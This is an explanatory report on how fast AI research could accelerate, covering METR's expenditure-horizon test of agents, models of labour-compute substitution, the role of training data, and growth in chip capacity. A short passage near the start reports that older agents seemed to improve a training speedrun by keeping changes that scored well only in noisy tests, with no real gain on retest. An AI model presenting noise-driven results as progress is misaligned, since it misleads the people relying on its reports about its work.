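The estimate for humans is rough. Answers from two of the contest's most active participants implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. An AI model's estimate of the effort behind recent contributions was similar.

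METR then ran six agents starting from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. After spending more than $10,000, it estimated their horizons at between $0 and $3,000. At $2,500 for each 1% improvement, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to about 1.2%.

The final algorithms from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were no faster than the starting point when METR retested them. The models had appeared to make progress because they kept changes that happened to do well in noisy tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

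In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, because the agents had constant access to a large set of chips and probably used it wastefully. A more careful setup would reach the same result for less money. METR does not expect these savings to change the horizon much, since the agents' progress had levelled off and cheaper experiments would be unlikely to raise the maximum.

An error in the cost of human work would change every horizon, but would probably leave the ranking of the models intact. Other limits are harder to correct:

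- The test covers agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either.
- Earlier contestants had already used AI, so some of the improvements that agents find easily may have been gone.
- OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on this problem.

The results are also becoming outdated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that they leave out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 pursues fewer dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance. Fewer steps would mainly lower costs, while a much longer horizon would require the newer models to find improvements that Opus 4.8 could not find however much was spent.

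### Early gains that run out

An agent that can beat a person with $1,000 to spend won't necessarily beat a person with $10,000 when it is run ten times. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, comparing the agent to a robot that picks apples but can reach only the lower branches. The robot clears those branches quickly and cheaply. A second robot of the same height then has nothing left to pick, while people with ladders can still reach the remaining apples.

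In this model, how much an agent can add depends on how much other agents have already done, not on how much people have done, because people pick from all parts of the tree and leave the proportion of low apples unchanged. An algorithm that only people have worked on, even for years, should therefore offer an agent plenty of quick gains. Those gains are gone once another agent of the same ability has worked on the algorithm.

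*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum version of the same essay, very loosely estimates that agents in March 2026 could add about as much as a month of professional work before getting stuck. METR's later result is much smaller, since $3,000 buys only 20 hours of work at its assumed wage. Prior use of AI in the speedrun may explain part of the difference. A month may also have been too generous for a problem that skilled people had already optimised heavily.

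Each new generation of models can make improvements that the previous one could not, so progress jumps and then halts again. A company that sees a burst of improvements after adopting a new model could easily mistake it for a lasting increase in the rate of progress. To check, the company could keep the same model working on the same problem and see whether each additional $1,000 spent still brings improvements.

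Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labour as abundant, so making agents cheaper to run has no effect in it. The model also takes as given the height an agent can reach, although acceleration depends on how much higher the next AI model reaches and how much of that increase comes from improvements its predecessors found. If agents eventually keep pace with people at every budget, the two cost curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR would then measure agents as it now measures people, by the cost of each further 1% improvement.

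## Estimating how far research effort can replace experiment compute

Estimates of the return to research combine staff and chips into one quantity, research effort, and in the past the two grew together. If AI made labour plentiful while the stock of chips stayed the same, progress would depend on how well extra labour could make up for the experiments there weren't enough chips to run.

### The CES production function

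Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let L be research labour and K experiment compute, each as a multiple of its present level. Research output, Y, is then

Y = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ measures how much output depends on compute at the start. If γ is 0.5, 1% more compute brings 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. The σ in Tadepalli's model instead describes substitution between research tasks, so its value of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of AI automation, is a poor guide to how well labour replaces experiments.

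If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The compute term stays the same. With chips fixed, output therefore can't rise above

ceiling = (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times present output if σ is 0.5, and 32 times if σ is 0.83. When σ is 0.5, the function reduces to 1/(γ + (1 − γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law again. There is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more, and extra labour adds nothing if σ is 0.

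| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

With ten times the labour, output differs little between σ = 0.71 and σ = 1. A company could therefore get good results from its first wave of AI researchers and still not know whether it was approaching a low ceiling.

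The ceiling also depends heavily on compute's weight.

| σ | Ceiling if compute's weight is one third | One half | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |

These limits apply to research output, and the pace of progress would rise by less than output if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ, the exponent that accounts for this duplication, is 0.7, a 32-fold rise in output makes efficiency grow about 11 times as fast. Once output is close to its ceiling, progress slows again as ideas get harder to find.

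### The case between a ceiling and none

At σ = 1 the CES function becomes the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

Adding labour can then always raise output, but less than proportionally. If compute's weight is two thirds, doubling labour with the number of chips fixed raises output by only 26%, and doubling output takes eight times the labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for self-sustaining acceleration. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers and that better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. The condition depends on σ:

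- **Above 1:** the return to research must exceed 1.
- **Exactly 1:** the return multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1.
- **Below 1:** ideas must get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off the acceleration.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, holding compute fixed therefore multiplies the return by labour's weight. If that weight is one third, a return of 1 becomes 0.33, and even the highest central estimate in the previous section, 1.89, becomes 0.63.

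If companies spend efficiently, labour's weight equals its share of research spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70% for research and development in general, based on US National Science Foundation data. AI companies spend a far larger share of their money on compute.

OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries in 2024. Epoch AI based its estimate of the company's compute spending on press reports that list $3 billion for training and $1 billion, spread over several years, for research. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two, so Epoch AI combined them in its total of about $5 billion.

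Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for everything else, only part of which went to paying researchers.

| Basis for labour's share | Share | Return needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development in general | 70% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI 2024: salaries against $1 billion of research compute | 41% | 2.4 |
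| OpenAI 2024: estimated total pay against all research compute except final runs | 28% | 3.6 |
| Anthropic 2025: all non-compute expenses against research compute | at most 41% | at least 2.4 |

The third row uses Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salaries make up 40% of total pay. All the company figures imply a required return above 1.89. Only the published ranges in the previous section that reach well above 2 allow acceleration in this case.

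### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method starts from the idea that a company chooses the cheapest mix of labour and compute for the research it wants to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, it uses more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

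log(compute per employee) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 0.6. If it uses a hundred times as much, σ is 2.

Headcounts came from PitchBook, a company database, and don't separate researchers from other staff. Pay data came from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

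Experiment compute was the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu calculated it by dividing published estimates of each company's training compute by three because, according to a press report, OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and every year.

The first version of the model counts compute directly and gives σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training runs, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and σ = 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

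The two versions give different results because they use different prices. Suppose wages stay constant, compute becomes ten times cheaper, frontier training runs become a hundred times larger, and the company spends a larger share of its budget on compute. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one that grows with the frontier costs ten times as much. If experiments can stay the same size, the company has shifted its spending towards something that became cheaper, as expected if labour and compute are substitutes. If experiments have to grow with the frontier, it has shifted its spending towards something that became more expensive, which suggests that it needed those experiments.

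Whitfill and Wu tested several variations. The numbers in brackets are standard errors that allow for uncertainty in the data.

| Variation | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
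| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

Rising productivity in AI research could increase both pay and the use of compute, which would look like substitution. To guard against this, they used general wages for skilled workers in each company's area to isolate changes in pay that had other causes. The estimates were 2.77 and 0.13.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every variation, but using the adjusted price of compute lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is below 1. Taken literally, that implies a ceiling of about 325 times present output with equal weights, although the estimate is close enough to 1 that there may be no ceiling.

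The assumption of a fixed ratio between research and training compute weakens the second column's results, even though they look stable. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments each company can run never changes, so once the calculation accounts for the size of training runs, only headcount can respond to prices. The estimate near zero therefore shows that headcount didn't respond much, but it can't show how companies traded experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

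Their one argument for the second version is that adding the size of training runs to the calculation greatly changes the estimate of σ, which shouldn't happen if the first version is correct. However, if both versions are wrong, the second could be further from the truth.

### Objections to the estimate

One reader of an early version of the paper calculated that its method put OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That would have cost around $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. In reply, Whitfill and Wu showed that an undercount changes only the constant, not σ, if it is unrelated to relative prices. They agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the result.

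Another reader questioned whether companies choose the cheapest mix of labour and compute. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. Labour would then have about 2.5 times the weight of compute, so an efficient company would spend about 2.5 times as much on it. But reported figures imply that OpenAI spent only 0.7 times as much on salaries as on research compute. A company may be unable to hire and train people quickly enough, or may get its chips at a discount. Whitfill and Wu accepted that hiring and training costs could bias their estimate and suggested adding the previous year's headcount as a partial correction.

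The data also don't distinguish between kinds of labour. Companies can hire more researchers but not ones who think ten times faster, so past spending can't show whether faster thinking would replace experiments better than extra staff does. σ could also fall as labour became abundant, in which case progress could accelerate until σ dropped below 1 and then slow down.

### If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper

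Another objection, which Whitfill and Wu largely accepted, is to the assumption that the supply of experiments is fixed. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, trials on such models also need half as much compute. The same chips can then support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, σ no longer matters, and acceleration requires only a return above 1.

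This also affects the estimate of σ, because compute would have become cheaper for researchers faster than rental prices fell. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate that counts compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89.

Whitfill and Wu replied that the argument fails if experiments have to keep up with the frontier. Better algorithms make the largest training runs more effective by the same factor as the experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same. The company could avoid this, at least for a while, by keeping the capability of its test models fixed and training them with less and less compute.

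The two kinds of efficiency might also improve at different rates, since experiments consist largely of training models and AI labour consists of running them. If σ is below 1, the slower kind would then determine the overall rate of progress, much as in Tadepalli's model.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, the condition for acceleration on fixed chips becomes:

(return to research) × [γ × a + (1 − γ) × b] > 1

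Here a is the percentage rise in the number of useful experiments when efficiency rises by 1%, and b is the corresponding rise in AI research labour. The term in brackets is the response of research effort to efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues split into two parts. Suppose the return is 1 and compute's weight is two thirds. If the compute needed per experiment falls in step with efficiency gains (a = 1), b has to exceed 1. If it doesn't fall at all (a = 0), b has to exceed 3. Nobody has measured b directly.

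A calculation like this also corrects a common misuse of the CES function, which describes only how labour and compute combine at one time. A low σ means that adding labour this year would do little for this year's output, but σ alone can't be used to predict whether this year's discoveries will make the same chips more productive next year. That prediction requires making the CES function part of an equation that tracks how improvements accumulate, such as the Jones equation.

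### Evidence from other industries

Both sides have drawn on estimates from other industries because there is no reliable one for AI. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI, which cites an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that if σ were this low in AI research, a software-only acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

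In the Forethought article, Tom Davidson reconstructs this as a ceiling of about 6 times the present pace, assuming equal weights. He says economic estimates in general imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times. He gives several reasons for expecting a higher σ in AI research.

In studies of other industries, the ratio of labour to capital usually varies by about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the CES function over such a range. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution also tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson expects AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years.

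Factory data also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. On the effect of better researchers, Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. This is weak evidence because it rests on guesses from eight people.

Davidson also thinks the implied ceilings are too low. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could achieve, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labour and compute, this puts σ between 0.83 and 1. Most of his case for that range rests on this judgement, and somebody who expects a ceiling of 5 could use the same reasoning to argue for a lower σ. With a weight of two thirds on compute, however, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of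 only 7.6, which he would consider implausible.

Past growth in compute and labour is some evidence for a high σ. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, while research labour grew by three or four. If σ were far below 1, labour would by now be the only bottleneck and extra chips would be nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them. But this argument works only if experiments can stay the same size. The number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than total compute, so the same history is also consistent with a low σ between labour and those experiments.

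Davidson responds to the claim that only near-frontier experiments matter by suggesting that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress doesn't appear to have slowed over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs grew much faster than the global supply of AI compute.

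The second answer is weaker for individual companies. A developer that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can also spend 100 times as much on experiments, and so run as many near-frontier trials as before. How much small trials can achieve is also uncertain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute most past gains to changes that help more at larger scales. Josephson, of the University of Chicago, describes research that similarly suggests the improvements with the greatest benefit at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

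AI can improve by several routes, including better software around a model or new training data, and Davidson argues that it is enough for one of them to avoid the compute limit. Such a route would raise the effective σ, but a route whose experiments need little compute may run out of improvements sooner.

Davidson concludes that compute probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He says that varying σ between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. In the first table above, however, 1,000 times the labour raises research output to 10 times the present level if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if σ is 1, which is already a threefold difference.

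He very tentatively puts the chance of an explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If efficiency normally triples each year, this equals about ten and a half years of progress, so the pace would have to average more than ten times normal. A ceiling of 6 would rule this out even if ideas didn't get harder to find. It would still allow the "several years of progress in one" that Ho and Whitfill use as their definition, so the 10% to 40% doesn't apply to that milder case.

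### What the split of compute shows

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and a minority of MiniMax's and Z.ai's, so most of the compute was left for uses where extra labour could economise. Epoch AI calculated the cost of GPT-4.5's final run from the cluster's size, the run's length and the price of chips, and estimated the rest from the compute used to train other models. Denain and Wu applied a similar method to the stock-market filings of the two Chinese companies. Those companies spent only $141 million and $216 million on research compute over a year, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest developers.

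Most research compute therefore goes to work that better planning might reduce, though some of that work, such as generating synthetic data, isn't strictly experimentation.

The split also doesn't determine σ. A company might spend nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs because it can't make progress without experiments, or because running another trial costs less than paying someone to work out the answer. In the CES function, spending shares at one moment set compute's weight but are compatible with any value of σ.

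Comparing leading companies with followers could be more informative. A company that can learn from the leaders which methods work should need fewer experiments of its own, and final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as this predicts, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, though Denain and Wu say this figure is too low because they couldn't remove the cost of developing those models from the total. They consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

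Newer disclosures cover more spending but give less detail. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. The company doesn't disclose how much went to each. Even a complete breakdown would show only what Anthropic chose to buy at current prices. Randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams would measure how much progress they make with less compute.

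## Testing how much progress depends on new data

Published estimates of the return to research leave out data as an input and count gains from better data as algorithmic efficiency. If better data produced much of the past efficiency gain, AI researchers would need to supply better data as well as better methods to keep up the pace.

### Kinds of training data

A language model first learns from text that people have put on the web. Developers filter this text and add synthetic text, which other models have written. They also pay experts to write examples, such as step-by-step solutions to hard problems, and build reinforcement learning environments for models to practise in. Finally, they collect data from outside their own computers, including records of how customers use a product and the results of physical experiments.

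| Kind of data | Can AI labour produce it? | Main cost | How supply grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | No, AI can only find and clean it | Collection and storage | Slowly |
| Filtered and synthetic text | Yes | Compute | With compute, though filtering runs out |
| Expert-written examples | Partly, where AI is as good as the experts | Specialists' pay | With spending |
| Reinforcement learning environments | Increasingly, with human help | Engineering time and compute | With labour, including AI labour |
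| Real use and physical experiments | No, AI can only plan and analyse them | Access, equipment and waiting | At the pace of outside events |

A company's data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Poor coverage means that the data lacks examples of some skills. For instance, a company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how an analyst builds one, and collecting more finished spreadsheets would not fill that gap.

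### Two explanations of the same gains

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, a much stronger model that Alibaba released in 2025. Their designs and training setups are almost identical, so he attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training dataset, which is also much closer to the tasks that people test. Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field, not detailed evidence. His comparison also doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of compute, because training on more data takes more compute.

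Anson Ho makes a related argument in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At his estimated rate of tenfold a year, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for the differences between their designs to explain. However, some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

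The opposing view is that better algorithms make the same data go further. Ho and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an equation for a model's error in predicting text:

error = c₁ ÷ N^a + c₂ ÷ D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that progress in algorithms has the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year. They attributed 48.6% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3 to larger models, 32.4% to larger datasets, 16.8% to more efficient use of data and 2.1% to more efficient use of parameters.

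Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that data won't become a bottleneck. But cleaner text would also make models appear to learn more from each piece of data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better data from better use of data, so their result is compatible with Millidge's claim.

### Swapping data and methods

An experiment can separate the two explanations by training some models with old methods on new data and others with new methods on old data, using equal compute. If Millidge is right, old methods with new data should produce most of the total improvement. If better methods matter more, new methods with old data should produce most of it.

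The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran this test for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training method and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The methods ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered set.

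The study trained models with compute budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 operations and looked for the best model size for each combination of data, methods and budget. Prediction error isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so the study scored them on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12.0-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold.

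This result supports Millidge but doesn't necessarily contradict Gundlach and colleagues. The design left out the two largest algorithmic gains they identified. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from older networks came before the period studied. The study also used the best model size for every combination, which removed any gain from learning to balance model size and data. In addition, Gundlach and colleagues measured error in predicting text, which may capture little of the benefit of data chosen to improve benchmark scores.

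The result may not hold for large models either. Small models can store little, so careful selection of their training text helps them a lot. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean set. Patel and Han add that much research on methods has aimed to keep large training runs stable, which doesn't help small ones.

The choice of benchmark also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with general questions in English. The two collections might have ranked differently on a coding benchmark.

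### Why the gain has no clean split

New data may work better with new methods, or the two may produce some of the same gains. Suppose the four combinations of old and new data and methods in a swap test score as follows.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 40 | 52 |
| New methods | 44 | 60 |

New data alone add 12 points and new methods alone add 4, but together they add 20. The extra 4 points are the interaction term, which appears only when both changes are made. Data account for 60% of the improvement if they change first and 80% if they change second. Ho and colleagues used the Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders and would give 70% here. This average splits the interaction equally by convention and doesn't measure which change caused it.

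In Patel and Han's experiment, the sum of a data effect and a methods effect explained 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They ran each combination only once, so interaction between data and methods can't be separated from noise in the remaining 12%.

The interaction between data and methods appears larger when gains are measured in compute. Multiplying the separate gains gives about 44-fold, but changing both data and methods produced a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The effects can add up in scores without multiplying in compute, because a score need not rise by the same amount each time compute doubles. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, data account for 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale when they change first and 52% when they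 change second. At this small scale, data therefore account for at least half of the gain in either order.

### One-off and renewable gains

AI labour may be able to produce some of the gains that come from data. Most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so much of the improvement came from choosing better text. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could do this kind of work by training models on different selections and comparing the results.

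Filtering can't continue to bring large gains, because a company that has already removed the worst text has less to gain from removing more. This could greatly reduce acceleration, since data account for about two thirds of progress on a logarithmic scale, based on the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7. If progress from data stopped completely and nothing replaced it, a return to research of 1 would fall to about a third. The actual fall should be smaller, since developers are already turning to other kinds of data. Cunningham and colleagues consider filtering a one-time boost but think developers may be able to keep expanding the data used after pretraining, partly by automating its production.

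The supply of human text is limited too. In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This 2024 estimate counts only text good enough for training and allows for training on it more than once. They forecast that, if trends continued, developers would train on datasets about as large as the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

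Reaching that point would not stop progress, because better methods can get more out of the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives direct evidence of this from experiments that limited models to 200 million tokens but allowed as much compute as was useful. Training two models of 300 million parameters and combining their predictions could work better than training one model of 600 million. However, these methods help only with enough compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would ease its data shortage but worsen its compute shortage.

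### What companies spend on data

Few figures exist for how much companies spend on data. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. Millidge notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025. As far as he can tell, most of that money came from large AI developers. He thinks it plausible that spending on data grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as spending on compute, but says he doesn't have enough evidence to claim this.

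These sums are significant compared with the estimated $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. But spending could grow much faster than the supply of useful data, because suppliers have moved from crowdsourced work to more expensive examples by qualified specialists. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. A company could measure supply more directly by counting the examples and environments it buys and testing how much each batch improves an AI model.

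Millidge sees the need for so much handmade data as a sign that current systems lack something essential to general learning. Writing examples and environments by hand for every task would be slow and extremely expensive. Whether AI labour changes this depends on how good AI-made data are.

### Data that AI systems make

One established technique is distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can therefore reproduce an existing ability with little additional compute, but this example doesn't show that it can improve the best models.

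Distillation may not always require a larger teacher. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, distilling a 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size and design lowered prediction error.

AI can also help decide which data a model needs next. *Piccolo* (2026) revised a decision-making model and its training data together. Longer training on a fixed set of examples raised some scores slightly but lowered performance on other tasks. The paper concluded that revising the data was a better use of compute than training for longer. Such revisions would be a renewable source of gains only if they kept helping round after round.

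The employee who made about a thousand environments told the Georgetown workshop that AI tools already speed up building them. But according to Forethought, what models learn through reinforcement learning still transfers fairly poorly to other tasks. If that continues, automating AI research could require separate environments for most parts of the work.

Forethought also expects data to become harder to improve once they are better than anything the best human experts could supply. Until then, developers can copy skills people already have or ask a model to rebuild human-written software. After that, AI systems have to create better examples themselves, which takes thinking time and compute. They can do this where checking an answer is easier than finding it.

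New methods are also harder for models to learn. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and later models would learn much less from a few AI-written papers. Researchers could test for this problem now by comparing how well agents use familiar methods with how well they use equally difficult methods that are missing from their training data.

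Forethought argues that these delays would slow an acceleration without preventing it, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took. If every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. This argument depends on the proportional delay staying about the same. In the earlier toy example with an overall return of 1.3, each doubling of efficiency takes about 19% less time than the last. If the factor by which data lengthens each doubling grew by more than 23% each time, progress would slow down instead. No published measurements show whether the proportional delay from getting better data is constant or rising.

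### Why data limits bind unevenly

A shortage of data would hold back some abilities much more than others. An agent can complete 100 successive rounds of trial and correction in under three and a half hours if each test takes two minutes, but needs almost two years if each round requires a week-long laboratory procedure. More laboratories would allow more trials at once but would not shorten the time needed for 100 successive rounds.

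This difference could keep an acceleration narrow, with programming and mathematics advancing faster than biology. It also affects AI research, where code is plentiful but examples of good research judgement are much scarcer, and it can take months to find out whether a project was worth choosing. Forethought considers it plausible that a lack of such data will significantly delay the automation of AI research.

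For ordinary jobs, some of the missing data would be quick to collect. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to allow this, since their data can give them an advantage over competitors. Recordings also can't show whether a decision was right if its outcome takes years to appear.

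Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. The guess depends on AI by then needing no more examples than a person does to learn a job. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much progress language models have made towards learning from so few examples. It expects that, with today's methods, collecting enough data to automate the whole economy would take years or decades.

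## Measuring the limits set by chips, power and training time

A shortage of chips or electricity limits how fast computing capacity can grow, but researchers can still find better algorithms for the chips they already have. People who argue that the power grid will prevent a rapid acceleration often overlook this possibility.

A shortage matters most for forecasts that extrapolate past trends in capability, since growing compute produced much of those trends. It also matters for forecasts in which AI revenue pays for ever more chips. A forecast of software-only acceleration assumes a fixed stock of chips, so late deliveries would not undermine it. Such an acceleration could still fail if research needs more experiments than those chips can run, or if better methods improve results only in larger training runs. All of these forecasts also depend on how long training runs and experiments take,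 because extra chips can shorten them only so far.

Compute would also keep growing for years if spending on chips stopped rising. Suppose the world adds 2.5 times as much capacity each year as the year before, so the latest year's additions make up 60% of the total. If additions then stayed level, the total would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. Epoch AI, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), likewise sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" if compute growth slows.

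### World computing capacity

Chip makers often don't disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder. Epoch expresses these sales as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Total sales reached about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running because installation takes time. The number running was about 16 million if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. An error in the delay changes the estimated number of running chips much more than its growth rate.

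Total computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, close to the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues use. But more recent data from Epoch AI show that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at this rate, annual growth in the total will also fall towards 2.5-fold. Over three years, compute would grow about 36-fold at the faster rate and 16-fold at the slower one. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

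The leading developers' computing capacity has grown faster than the world total. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, using the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably had. An estimate based on the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar result.

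OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows because others still use most AI chips. Together, the two companies probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

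| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | 2.5-fold | 2024 to mid-2026 |
| OpenAI's computing power | about 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3-fold | August 2024 to June 2026 |
| Power capacity of the largest site | 2.3-fold | mid-2024 to September 2026 |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold (4 to 6) | since 2020 |

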